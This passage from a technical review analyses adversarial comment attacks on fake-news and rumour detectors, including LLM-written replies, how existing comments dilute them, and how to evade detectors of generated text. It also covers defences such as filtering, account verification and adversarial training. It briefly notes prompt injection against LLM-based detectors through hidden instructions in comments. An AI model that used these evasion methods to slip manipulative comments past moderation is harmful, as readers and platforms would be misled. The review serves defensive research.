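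With co-attention, comments share a fixed total of weight, so ten later comments of small talk might take less weight from an adversarial comment than ten detailed objections would. But in dEFEND's example about citizenship, the weights were fairly even across 148 comments. If that is typical, later comments would dilute an adversarial comment about as much under co-attention as in a plain average.

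### When the detector runs

A reversal requires the detector to run again. If it runs only once, comments posted after that have no effect on the verdict.

What an attack must achieve also depends on how the platform uses the detector's label. If the platform removes an article the first time the detector labels it fake, a demotion attack has to work only once, because removal also ends the thread. Under the same policy, a promotion attack has to work every time the detector runs, for as long as people keep commenting. Measuring success at a single moment is therefore a better test of demotion than of promotion.

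A detector's verdicts change over time even without an attacker. *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning* (2019) reports that most posts appear in the first few hours after publication. Its detector was most accurate with 24 hours of posts on Weibo and 48 hours on Twitter. Accuracy fell slightly with 84 hours of posts, which the paper attributes to rumours and genuine news spreading in increasingly similar ways. *Rumour detection using graph neural network and oversampling in benchmark Twitter dataset* (2022) tested detectors at several points after the first tweet and found that their early performance fluctuated.

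*CED* (2018) tries to find the "Credible Detection Point", the moment when a verdict becomes reliable. It defines this as the moment when the predicted probability of a label first reaches a set threshold. Training rewards the model for reaching the threshold early and for staying above it as more reposts arrive. If a platform acted at that point, the attacker would have to post before it. A model that stays stable as ordinary reposts arrive could still change its verdict in response to a comment written to change it.

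### Longer threads in the MALCOM experiments

Besides empty threads, Le and colleagues tested MALCOM on GossipCop threads with up to 20 existing comments. They measured each attack's size by its attack ratio, the number of adversarial comments divided by the number already in the thread. In the white-box test, MALCOM's success rate stayed at or above 80% with an attack ratio of 40%. Universal triggers, the next best method, needed a ratio of 100% to do the same. For an article with 20 comments, that means adding 8 comments with MALCOM or 20 with universal triggers.

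If the classifier simply averaged the comments, a ratio of $r$ would give the attacker's comments a share of $r/(1+r)$, which is 29% for MALCOM and 50% for the triggers. Each MALCOM comment would then have to differ from the genuine average 1.75 times as much as each trigger comment to move the result equally far. This is only a rough guide, because the surrogate was a recurrent network rather than an average.

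The surrogate's baseline on empty threads was 42%. If that baseline were the same here, an 80% rate would mean the attack changed about two thirds of the remaining verdicts, compared with 97% on empty threads. Existing comments may therefore have offered more protection than the published rates suggest.

Against unseen detectors, MALCOM's success rose with the length of the thread at every ratio above 40%. This need not contradict dilution, because at a fixed ratio the attacker posts more comments in a longer thread. Eight generated comments are less likely than two to all fail against a detector the attacker has never tested. The older attacks improved little as threads grew.

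The 20-comment maximum is below the GossipCop average of about 24 comments per article. At a ratio of 40%, an attack on a thread of 300 comments would require 120 more, and the experiment doesn't show whether that ratio would still be enough. Le and colleagues limited the detectors to the first ten comments when they measured clean accuracy, but the detectors must have used more than ten here, because comments added to a thread of 20 would otherwise have changed nothing.

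### Adding replies to a conversation

Newer attacks choose where in a conversation to add text. In *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked rumour detectors that represent a conversation as a tree, with the original post at the root and the replies as branches. A graph neural network processes the tree, so a reply's effect depends on its position. Their method, HMIA-LLM, uses a language model to write the replies.

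Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SINCon*, ran the same attack to test a defence. The language model writes a message, and the program asks for another if the message is too similar to the original post. It then attaches the reply to the message with the highest influence score,

$$I_u=\sqrt{d_u d_v},$$

where $d_u$ is the number of messages connected to message $u$ and $d_v$ is the number connected to one of its neighbours. A reply to a busy part of the conversation should affect the verdict more. The program repeats these steps until the detector stops labelling the post a rumour or until it has added 50 replies. MALCOM, by contrast, tries to keep comments on topic, so a filter for irrelevant text might catch more of these replies.

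The damage varied greatly between detectors. On Weibo, GACL's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 49.3%, while GARD's fell only from 92.6% to 91.0% in its best case. The attack targets only rumours, which make up about half of the dataset. If the accuracy covers all the test conversations, GACL missed nearly every rumour.

The relative size of a fifty-reply attack varies widely because the conversations range from 10 posts to about 60,000. At the average lengths of 816 posts on Weibo and 1,111 on Twitter, the attack ratios would be about 6% and 5%, far below MALCOM's 40%. In a conversation of 10 posts, the ratio would be 500%. A few huge conversations may account for much of the average. Success rates for conversations of different lengths would show how much the choice of position helps.

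Timing makes the experiment less realistic. The conversations last an average of 66 days on Twitter and 103 on Weibo, and the program adds its replies to the finished record, when most people have probably stopped reading. The program also stops as soon as the classifier's verdict changes, which leaves little or no margin against later comments. In the illustrative thread, six adversarial comments were just enough to change the verdict, and three later comments reversed it.

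### What a frozen thread leaves out

MALCOM's generator doesn't receive the existing comments. They affect its training only through the surrogate's prediction, so the generator can learn what tends to work across many threads but can't respond to a particular one. It may repeat a claim that other commenters have already refuted. It also writes each comment without taking account of the others it generates for the same article.

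Le and colleagues divide an attack into three phases: choosing articles, generating comments and posting them. They study only the second. Their program adds all the comments at once, and nobody replies or posts anything afterwards.

An attacker working on a live thread would need some idea of how much more it will grow. *Quantifying Uncertainty in a Predictive Model for Popularity Dynamics* (2020) uses a Hawkes process, in which each comment temporarily raises the rate at which others arrive. From the comments so far, the model estimates how much each branch will still grow and gives a 95% prediction interval. If such a forecast put the illustrative thread's final size at 15 to 50 genuine comments, the attacker would need 8 to 26 of his own, so planning for the worst case could mean posting three times as many as necessary.

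Such a model also implies that adversarial comments attract replies. If every comment draws half a direct reply on average, and those replies draw others at the same rate, each comment leads to $0.5+0.25+0.125+\dots=1$ more. If all the replies to the attacker are genuine and score +1, each adversarial comment has a net effect of −1 instead of −2, and he needs eleven instead of six to overcome the first ten genuine comments. Replies from people who believe him would have the opposite effect, and neither effect would show up in an experiment on a frozen thread.

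Simulated platforms come closer to a live thread. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) uses OASIS, a simulator in which up to a million accounts run by language models can post, comment and follow one another. At each step, a recommendation system shows the accounts new posts and they respond. The paper adds shared channels and a group memory so that malicious accounts can coordinate. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) studies manipulation in a similar setting and finds that countermeasures reduce polarization, but not to its level before the manipulation. It measures the simulated users' opinions rather than a classifier's output, which can change even when those opinions don't. Running a classifier after every step of such a simulation would show how long an adversarial comment continues to mislead it.

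### Attacking a stream before it ends

Research on other kinds of data has dealt with the unknown future more directly. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, considered a classifier that judges a whole stream $x_1,\dots,x_n$ while the attacker sees it arrive piece by piece. His change at time $t$ can depend only on earlier data:

$$r_t=g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1}),$$

where $d$ is the delay needed to compute the change and carry it out. An attacker who acts at the start can affect everything but has seen nothing. At the end he has seen everything but has nothing left to change. A universal trigger resembles the first case, because the attacker chooses it before seeing the text.

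Gong and colleagues trained a network to imitate an attack that had access to the complete input. They tested it on one-second voice commands such as "yes" and "stop", where the network had to time five short bursts of noise while the person was speaking. The network succeeded up to 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best attack with the full recording.

Not knowing what comes next explains only part of the gap. On average, the bursts were 0.1135 seconds away from the times chosen by the attack that the network imitates. Even after the network had received the whole command, its predictions were off by 0.1091 seconds, so Gong and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from imperfect imitation. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) also attacks live speech, by predicting a disturbance that will suit what the speaker says next.

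A commenter has an advantage over this attacker because he adds new items instead of altering existing ones. If he knows when the detector will run, he can wait until he has seen almost the whole thread before posting. But his comments can change what other people write, which is a disadvantage, whereas the noise in these tests didn't change what the speaker said.

Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, studied which items in a stream to attack when the attacker can make only a few attempts. They built on the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. To maximise the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first $n/e$, or 37%, and then take the first who is better than all of those. For a large $n$, this finds the best candidate about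 37% of the time.

If the employer can hire $k$ people, he aims to maximise their total value. The competitive ratio compares the expected total with what he could get if he saw every candidate before choosing. Mladenovic and colleagues' algorithm first observes part of the stream of candidates and records the $k$ best values. It then selects candidates that beat the lowest value on this list, updating the list each time, until it has chosen $k$. For long streams, its competitive ratio is at least 43%, 46% and 48% for $k=2$, 3 and 4.

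An attacker without access to the target has to estimate these values with a surrogate. Suppose an item truly among the best $k$ has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of being among the surrogate's best $k$. If the ratio is $C$ with the true values, it is at least $\gamma C$ with the surrogate's estimates. For $k=2$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the guarantee falls from 43% to 34%.

For comment attacks, the items could be newly published articles. An attacker with few accounts would save his comments for the articles where a surrogate model predicts the greatest effect. The theory fits only loosely, because he can return to an article he passed over, although genuine comments may accumulate while he waits. The guarantee also assumes that items arrive in random order, but news stories about the same event tend to arrive together.

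Mladenovic and colleagues tested the idea only on images. On small colour photographs, a simple attack that takes one step along the gradient fooled unseen classifiers 59% of the time when 1,000 images were chosen at random. Choosing them with the new algorithm raised this to 85%. A stronger attack that takes repeated steps rose from 69% to 80%, so the simple attack did better than the stronger one when both used the new algorithm. Some other results look wrong. For the stronger attack on handwritten digits, random selection scored 68% and the supposedly optimal selection 50%. If selection helps as much with articles, MALCOM's averages over all test articles understate what a selective attacker could achieve.

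### Tweets that feed stock predictions

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked a different kind of text stream. Their targets predict whether a share price will rise or fall the next day:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=f(c_{t-h:t},\,p_{t-h:t}),$$

where $c$ stands for tweets and $p$ for numerical market data, both from day $t-h$ to day $t$. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets or add anything to past days. He can post a quote tweet on day $t$ that repeats a real tweet with one word changed. In one example, a tweet about the mining company BHP said that details were "expected to be filled in". Replacing "filled" with "exercised" in the added tweet changed the prediction from a rise to a fall.

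One added tweet changed between 12% and 20% of correct predictions, depending on the model and the method used to choose the word. Random changes altered between 4.5% and 12%. Xie and colleagues attacked only correct predictions, so the rate without an attack is zero. Allowing changes to more tweets and words helped the attack only slightly.

They also directly compared editing with adding. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original than when both were in the input. A likely reason is that the original, when it remains, dilutes the altered tweet's effect. This supports the view that success rates for edit-based attacks are a poor guide to what a commenter can do.

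In a trading simulation over about two years, a portfolio that followed one model's predictions lost 25% of its starting value even without the attack, and 57% with it. Xie and colleagues report that the best accuracy for next-day predictions was only about 60%.

The input window here moves forward each day, so an adversarial tweet drops out after $h$ more days. An adversarial comment among the first ten stays in the input of a detector that uses only those ten. The attacker also knows that tomorrow's prediction uses tweets up to today, so he has a deadline for posting. Someone posting under a news article usually has no such information about the detector.

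## How stealth is tested

Before it reaches the detector, an adversarial comment may have to get past a spelling filter, a topic filter, a classifier trained to spot generated text, and human readers. Each checks for something different. "Her dad gave her a great smile", CopyCat's comment on the Zellweger article, has no misspellings and was written by a person, so it should pass a spelling filter and a generated-text classifier, but a topic filter might remove it. Adding "edit season edit" to the front makes it more likely to pass the topic filter but less likely to fool a reader.

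### Spelling and topic filters

Le and colleagues tested two filters together. One uses ScRNN, a neural network that recognises misspelled words, and removes any comment with more than one suspicious word. The other uses topic coherence, and removes any comment that scores more than 0.05 below the article's own title. This is a demanding standard because a title summarises the article, which most comments don't do.

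The filters cut HotFlip's success by about 66% and TextBugger's by about 68%. The similarity is surprising because TextBugger misspells words, while HotFlip usually swaps one ordinary word for another. But both attacks start from a copied human comment, and ScRNN removed about a third of these comments even without edits. If HotFlip's edits added no misspellings, the topic filter must have stopped about half of the rest.

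The size of the losses also suggests that Le and colleagues counted every removed comment as a failed attack. The surrogate outputs "real" about half the time when nobody attacks, so deleting every adversarial comment should return the success rate to roughly that level. But HotFlip averaged 88% against the surrogate, and a 66% cut brings this down to 30%. Counting removals as failures makes the filters look more protective than they are, since the detector will still pass some fake articles without an adversarial comment.

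The paper reports that MALCOM's success rate drops from nearly perfect to "only 0.64%" without its style module. This probably means 0.64, or 64%, because the paper's tables print success rates as fractions under the heading "Atk%". A rate of 0.64% would require the filters to stop more than 99% of the comments, even though these comments had higher average coherence than the human ones that CopyCat retrieved. If the figure is 64%, the style module helps comments pass the filters, but most attacks still succeed without it.

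The full version of MALCOM had the highest success rate under the filters. However, selecting by topic coherence gives it an advantage here too, so a filter based on a different measure of relevance would be a fairer check.

MALCOM's comments also failed the spelling test less often than genuine ones. Removing a third of genuine comments would leave an average GossipCop article with about 16 of its 24 comments, and a comment-aware detector would lose useful evidence. Unusually clean spelling helps a comment pass this filter, but a classifier trained on generated text could learn to recognize it.

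### Why BLEU can prefer generated comments

BLEU, the word-overlap score that rated MALCOM's comments above human ones, has a similar weakness. For each sequence length $n$, it uses the share of matches with the reference collection of human comments:

$$p_n=\frac{\text{sequences of }n\text{ words that match the reference}}{\text{all sequences of }n\text{ words in the comment}}.$$

The score combines these shares for several values of $n$.

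Suppose one comment is "this is so sad". All three of its word pairs are common, so $p_2$ is probably 1. Another comment is "Hollywood never forgave her for Bridget Jones's accent". If "her for" is its only word pair that occurs in the reference, $p_2$ is 1/7. The second comment is just as well written and more informative, but its BLEU score is far lower.

MALCOM's results on GossipCop suggest that it gained from such common phrases. Adding the attack and style modules raised its BLEU score but made its comments less varied. Its diversity score, where lower means more varied, rose from 1.664 to 2.520.

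BLEU penalises some bad writing. Adding a universal trigger to the copied comments lowered their score from 0.650 to 0.545. But a BLEU score above the human level is a sign that the comments differ from human ones, so it shouldn't count as evidence of stealth.

### MALCOM's human study

Le and colleagues also recruited over 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge comments on PHEME articles. The 95% intervals in this table are calculated from the reported accuracies and response counts.

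| Task | Responses | Accuracy | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a MALCOM comment as machine-written | 46 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Recognise a human comment as human-written | 56 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.45–0.71 |
| Pick the MALCOM comment from a pair | 120 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.45–0.63 |

The p-value is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Le and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that people were guessing. They acknowledge that MALCOM is not perfectly stealthy but conclude that its comments are very hard to tell from human ones.

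The study was too small to support that conclusion. An accuracy of 61% would have been significant with 100 responses (p ≈ 0.02), and about 58 would have been enough. If people could recognise 61% of MALCOM's comments, a test with 46 responses would miss this more than half the time. The first interval includes both guessing and an accuracy of 75%. The study would have needed nearly 400 responses to show, to within five percentage points, that people do no better than guessing.

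The first two tasks also need to be considered together, because somebody who called every comment machine-written would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so neither score alone measures the ability to tell the comments apart. The reported accuracies correspond to about 60 correct answers out of 101 across both tasks. (The 0.58 fits 32 correct out of 55, not 56.) If the responses are independent, the probability of doing this well by guessing is about 4%, so the combined result is significant.

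A later study had similar accuracies but far more responses. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked people to separate human tweets from tweets written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Accuracy was 61.2% for tweets from the standard model (2,212 judgements) and 53.9% for tweets from a version further trained on real tweets (2,156 judgements). Dawkins and colleagues call the second kind essentially undetectable to human readers. With this many judgements, 53.9% is clearly above chance, but it is still far too inaccurate for moderation.

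Careless answers may also have pulled accuracy in the MALCOM study towards 50%. Dawkins and colleagues checked for carelessness by including two tweets that were obviously machine-written, such as one that began "As an AI assistant". Of the 130 people in their first test, 51 labelled at least one of these as human-written, and the researchers discarded all answers from those 51. Both studies required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95%, but Le and colleagues describe no such check in the MALCOM study and discarded only responses that took under 30 seconds.

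Results also depend on who the readers are and what they expect. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on how well people recognise generated content, describes a test in which people chatted with a partner that might be a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% among those who had been warned and 52% among the rest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training raised accuracy only to about 55% in earlier research, but that people who use language models daily for writing recognised generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Ordinary readers of a thread get no warning, but an experienced moderator may be much harder to fool than the average test participant.

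### A 68% detector and a 99% claim

Le and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise MALCOM's comments using 91 features from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and linguistic categories. The classifier's accuracy was 68%, give or take 10 percentage points. They infer that it would remove about 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of genuine ones.

If a thread starts with equal numbers of generated and genuine comments, the attack ratio falls from 100% to 30/70, or about 43%. MALCOM still succeeded about 80% of the time at a similar ratio. Le and colleagues make the same argument about human moderators, assuming they would remove 60% of MALCOM's comments. But people in their study mistook 42% of genuine comments for generated ones. Moderators with these error rates would lower the ratio only to about 67%, so the attacker would do better than the calculation suggests.

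Koren and colleagues write that synthetic comments can be identified with 99% accuracy, but they don't say which detector produced that figure or what they tested it on. Their earlier project, *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, says only that detection is possible.

The choice of detector could explain most of the gap. LIWC features record the categories of words in a comment but not their order, and a comment of at most twenty words contains few of the categories. A neural classifier trained on MALCOM's output could also learn the phrases that MALCOM uses most often. Dawkins and colleagues found an equally large gap when they tested different detectors on the same GPT-4o tweets. A version of RoBERTa trained on such tweets was 99.9% accurate. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, was only 65.0% accurate, even with its threshold adjusted on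 similar tweets.

The comments may also have differed. If Koren and colleagues tested comments from their own copy of MALCOM and that copy was poorly trained, its comments may have repeated a few words, which would make them easy to spot. The share of genuine comments matters too, because if 99 in 100 were genuine, a classifier that labelled every comment genuine would be 99% accurate. The reported 99% is plausible for a classifier trained on the same generator's output, but a platform shouldn't assume it would get the same accuracy against an unfamiliar generator.

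### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when generated comments are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of comments that are generated, $d$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of genuine comments that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged comments that really are generated is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a platform applies the LIWC classifier to 10,000 comments, of which 100 are generated. It flags 70 of these and 2,970 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 70 of the 3,040 flagged comments, or 2.3%, are generated. A moderator who deleted everything flagged would remove about 42 genuine comments for each generated one.

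If 100 of 10,000 comments were generated, a detector with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 99 generated comments and 99 genuine ones, so half its flags would be wrong. A detector that caught 70% of the generated comments would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand genuine comments for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

However, if a thread is under heavy attack and half its comments are generated, 70% of the comments that the LIWC classifier flags are generated. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence when the platform already has reason to suspect the thread, such as a sudden burst of comments from new accounts. Detection studies usually test equal numbers of human and generated texts, so their accuracy figures apply more closely to such threads than to ordinary moderation.

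### How length affects detection

Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) and average the scores. The average is noisy for a short text, which makes detecting generated text and choosing a threshold harder. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this on encyclopaedia articles, news and product reviews, using generated text from two small language models. For each length, they set the threshold to flag about 5% of human texts. The last column shows the false alarms when Binoculars instead uses the 200-token threshold at every length.

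| Tokens | Detected by Binoculars | Detected by log-likelihood | Binoculars false alarms with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 6.8% |

The log-likelihood detector measures how probable a text is under a language model. At 10 tokens, it flagged generated text no more often than human text. Binoculars did better, but at 20 tokens, about the length of MALCOM's longest comments, it missed 87% of generated texts. If one comment in 100 were generated, only about 2.6% of the comments it flagged would be generated, hardly better than with the LIWC classifier.

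The false alarms in the last column follow from basic statistics. If the average score of human text is the same at every length, its random variation is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. For a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ at length $n_0$, the rate at length $n$ is then

$$\alpha(n)=1-\Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a share $1-\alpha$ of it lies. For $\alpha=5\%$, $n_0=200$ and $n=10$, the formula predicts 36%. The measured rate was 29.4%, and Janga and Zhan show that the scores are not quite normal.

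The log-likelihood detector errs in the opposite direction. Language models assign lower probability to short human texts on average, so a threshold set at 200 tokens gives only 1% false alarms at 10 tokens. The false alarm rate also depends on the type of text. At 50 tokens, one shared threshold for this detector flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news. A threshold that works for articles may therefore be badly wrong for comments.

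A trained detector works better on short text if it was trained on similar text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained separate detectors for each length of scientific text. At 25 characters, their AUC was already between 0.84 and 0.87. AUC is the probability that a random generated text gets a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that every detector it tested got worse as essays were cut from about 300 words to 50, but a trained RoBERTa model declined the least.

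In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to comment threads. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, replying where the user had replied and at about the same length. For messages of up to 50 characters, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.615, while a detector trained on the same kind of data reached 0.920. For messages above 150 characters, the AUCs were 0.780 and 0.990.

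Giving the language model the user's past replies in similar threads made its messages harder to detect, lowering the trained detector's AUC from 0.986 to 0.953. Messages from the larger of two language models were also harder to detect, which suggests that detection may be less accurate against today's best models.

### Unfamiliar generators and paraphrased tweets

The trained detector's high scores depended on training with similar text. Its AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.714 on a collection of real Twitter bots that it had not trained on. These bots were probably easier than average to catch, because researchers had found them through messages that revealed they were bots.

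Dawkins and colleagues show how much the way a tweet is generated matters. They compared a RoBERTa detector, trained anew on each kind of tweet, with GPTZero, a commercial detector that they used without further training. These are the accuracies for GPT-4o on equal numbers of human and generated tweets:

| How GPT-4o produced the tweets | Trained RoBERTa | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| From a topic and a stance | 99.9% | 94.5% |
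| One paraphrase of a human tweet | 90.0% | 68.7% |
| Three successive paraphrases of a human tweet | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| From a topic and a stance, after further training on real tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% |

A human tweet paraphrased by a language model was harder to detect than one the model wrote from scratch, presumably because it kept some of the original's wording. Further paraphrasing made it easier to detect, as more of the text came from the model. Dawkins and colleagues did not test the different case of paraphrasing generated text to hide its origin.

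Further training the model on real tweets had the largest effect, and GPTZero then did no better than chance. The 71.6% figure is also optimistic, because the RoBERTa detector was trained on examples from the same private model. When trained on examples from the standard GPT-4o instead, it was only about 50% accurate. Even when trained on the private model's tweets, it detected just 12.9% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, if one tweet in 100 were generated this way, only about one in nine flagged tweets would be a generated one.

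*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports less benefit from such training. Nine openly available models imitated replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and further training could leave their text no more human or even make it easier to detect. But the classifier was still only 70–80% accurate against the best settings, close to the 71.6% in the table. Toxicity and emotional tone were among the most reliable signs of generated text.

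They also generated 20 candidates for each reply and chose either the one a classifier scored as most human-like or the one closest in meaning to the real user's reply. Choosing the most human-like candidate made the replies less similar in meaning to the real ones, and choosing for meaning did not reliably make them look more human. An attacker who selects comments to evade a classifier that detects generated text may therefore end up with comments that fit the thread less well, which a topic filter could catch.

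Bot accounts are much easier to detect from several messages than from one. On the real Twitter bots, a detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues built on the language model mBERT had an AUC of 0.720 for single messages. Averaging its scores over 20 messages from the same account raised the AUC to about 0.97. Averaging can't help with a new account that posts a single adversarial comment.

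## Defending detectors that read comments

A platform can defend against adversarial comments by restricting who posts, removing suspicious comments before the detector runs, training the detector on attacked threads, or limiting how much any one comment can change the classification. Only the last of these can come with a mathematical guarantee, and there seems to be no published test of such a guarantee on news comments.

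### Restricting accounts and comments

Account verification, for example by phone number or identity document, makes each account more expensive for an attacker. It helps only if it deters attackers more than it deters ordinary readers. Suppose a thread has 20 genuine and 8 adversarial comments without verification, an attack ratio of 40%. MALCOM still succeeded about 80% of the time at that ratio. If verification keeps out three quarters of the adversarial comments and a quarter of the genuine ones, 2 adversarial and 15 genuine comments remain, and the ratio falls to 13%. If it keeps out half of each, the ratio is still 40% and the detector has lost 10 useful comments.

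The readers who drop out may also be the most valuable. A nurse who knows that a reassuring report about her hospital is false has good reason not to comment under her own name.

A milder rule would let anyone post but give the detector only the comments from established accounts. This would stop an attacker who opens a batch of accounts on the day of the attack, but not one who rents accounts with a good record, like those of the paid crowd workers in Wang and colleagues' attack.

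Filters that remove suspicious comments also affect genuine users. The spelling filter and the generated-text classifier that Le and colleagues tried would each remove about a third of human comments. Wei and colleagues point out that a detector built on a language model receives its instructions and the untrusted text in the same prompt, so an attacker can hide instructions in the text that bias the detector's judgement before it assesses the facts. They recommend isolating the prompt from untrusted text. Training a detector to resist misleading arguments wouldn't necessarily prevent this attack, because a hidden instruction can work without containing an argument.

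### How CogniDir adjusts its training

In adversarial training, a detector learns from attacked examples with their correct labels. *HAT4RD* (2021) applied this to a detector that uses a post and its replies, but focused on small changes to the wording. Tong and colleagues instead train their detector, CogniDir, on threads with whole malicious comments of three types: fact distortion, logical confusion and emotional manipulation. After each round of training, the program changes the mix so that the detector sees more of the types that mislead it most.

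To find the weak points, the program tests the detector on three validation sets, each with malicious comments of only one type. For type $j$ it records the accuracy $a_j$ and the average loss $\ell_j$, then turns the loss into a measure of confidence, $q_j=e^{-\ell_j}$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to the correct labels. The vulnerability score combines accuracy and confidence:

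$$s_j=-a_j\log q_j-(1-a_j)\log(1-q_j).$$

The program then adds 1 to each score and divides by the total to get each type's share of the malicious comments in the next round:

$$\bar p_j=\frac{s_j+1}{\sum_k(s_k+1)}.$$

Tong and colleagues describe this as the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. The program uses only the mean, so the formula amounts to ordinary normalisation. Adding 1 ensures that every type gets some share, but also brings the shares closer together.

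Here is one update with invented accuracies and losses:

| Type | Accuracy | Loss | Confidence | Score | Share | Share of six comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 29.6% | 1.78 |
| Logical confusion | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 33.5% | 2.01 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 36.9% | 2.21 |

Each article gets six comments per round, so the program has to convert these numbers to whole numbers. It rounds them down to 1, 2 and 2, then gives the remaining comment to the type with the largest fraction left over, which is fact distortion. Every type therefore gets two comments, the same as without the calculation, although the detector is much weaker against emotional manipulation. The split can change only when the largest and smallest shares differ by more than a sixth, or about 17 percentage points, and in the example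 they differ by 7.

The vulnerability score can also rise when the detector becomes more accurate. This happens when confidence is below one half and loss stays the same. If the detector's accuracy on emotional manipulation were 0.80 instead of 0.60, it would make half as many mistakes, but its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.82.

### What the training achieved

The table gives macro-F1 on attacked threads before and after robust training. The brackets show each detector's score on clean threads before robust training. L-Defense is a detector that uses a language model to extract evidence for and against a story.

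| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogniDir | 0.792 → 0.945 (0.955) | 0.728 → 0.947 (0.936) | 0.552 → 0.812 (0.822) |
| GenFEND | 0.578 → 0.867 (0.915) | 0.640 → 0.761 (0.892) | 0.456 → 0.606 (0.662) |
| dEFEND | 0.727 → 0.745 (0.902) | 0.557 → 0.585 (0.884) | 0.407 → 0.687 (0.648) |
| L-Defense | 0.706 → 0.759 (0.882) | 0.666 → 0.702 (0.860) | 0.343 → 0.709 (0.610) |

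The benefit of training varied widely between detectors. On Weibo16, it recovered 94% of what CogniDir had lost to the attack and 86% of what GenFEND had lost, but only 10% of dEFEND's loss. After training, CogniDir's advantage over GenFEND was statistically significant on all three datasets, although each comparison rests on three runs. CogniDir's mean attack success rate also fell to 0.116, which is lower than its rate before training when there were no malicious comments (0.145). That fits the suspicion that the attack success rate is really an error rate.

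The paper also lists gains for general language models, though these gains are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-32B's score on Weibo16 rises from 0.282 to 0.716, but Tong and colleagues say they did not train this model on the datasets, so it is unclear what changed. When the model always used its most probable answer, its score rose only from 0.495 to 0.529.

Some trained detectors did better on attacked threads than untrained ones had done on clean threads: CogniDir on Weibo20, and dEFEND and L-Defense on RumourEval-19. Malicious comments shouldn't make an article easier to classify, but the detectors may have learned to infer the opposite of what the comments claim. If the comments in the test always argue against the truth, a detector can learn that a thread full of assurances about an article's credibility means the article is fake. It would then do badly on an ordinary thread where readers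 praise a true story. Tong and colleagues appear to report scores after training only for attacked threads, so their results can't rule this out.

They found a similar problem when Qwen-32B alone wrote the comments for both training and testing. The trained detector scored 0.924 on RumourEval-19, well above its clean score of 0.822. They suspected the detector had learned to exploit that model's style, so they used three language models in the main experiments. But the training and test comments still came from the same three models. They acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test unseen language models or prompting strategies, and that generated comments can't fully represent the malicious comments people post. The trained detector might therefore do much worse against an attacker who uses a different model.

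The evidence for the adaptive part of the method is also puzzling. Averaged over the three datasets, full training raised F1 under attack by 21 points. The gain was only 5 points with random numbers in place of the vulnerability scores, and 10 with a softmax in place of the Dirichlet mean. Differences this large are hard to reconcile with the rounding rule, since in the invented example a softmax of the same scores also gives two comments of each type. The ablation doesn't include a fixed split of two comments of each type, which would show whether the adaptation matters.

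### Private training data

MALCOM's generator trained on the same data as the detectors it attacked. A platform could remove this advantage by labeling its own articles and keeping the labels private, though Le and colleagues didn't measure how much this would weaken the attack.

Keeping a detector secret probably offers little protection against newer attacks, since Tong and colleagues' comments worked without any information about the detectors or their training data. Secrecy is also incomplete if the platform displays its verdicts, because an attacker can train a surrogate on them, as He and colleagues did with account labels.

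Keeping all the training data secret would also harm publishers and readers. If the detector flagged a newspaper's true story, the newspaper couldn't check whether the data contains mislabelled stories. Outside researchers couldn't test whether the detector makes more mistakes on some topics or dialects. A platform could instead publish its news data and keep only its generated malicious comments secret. That would harm genuine users much less, because no reader wrote those comments.

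### Limiting the influence of each comment

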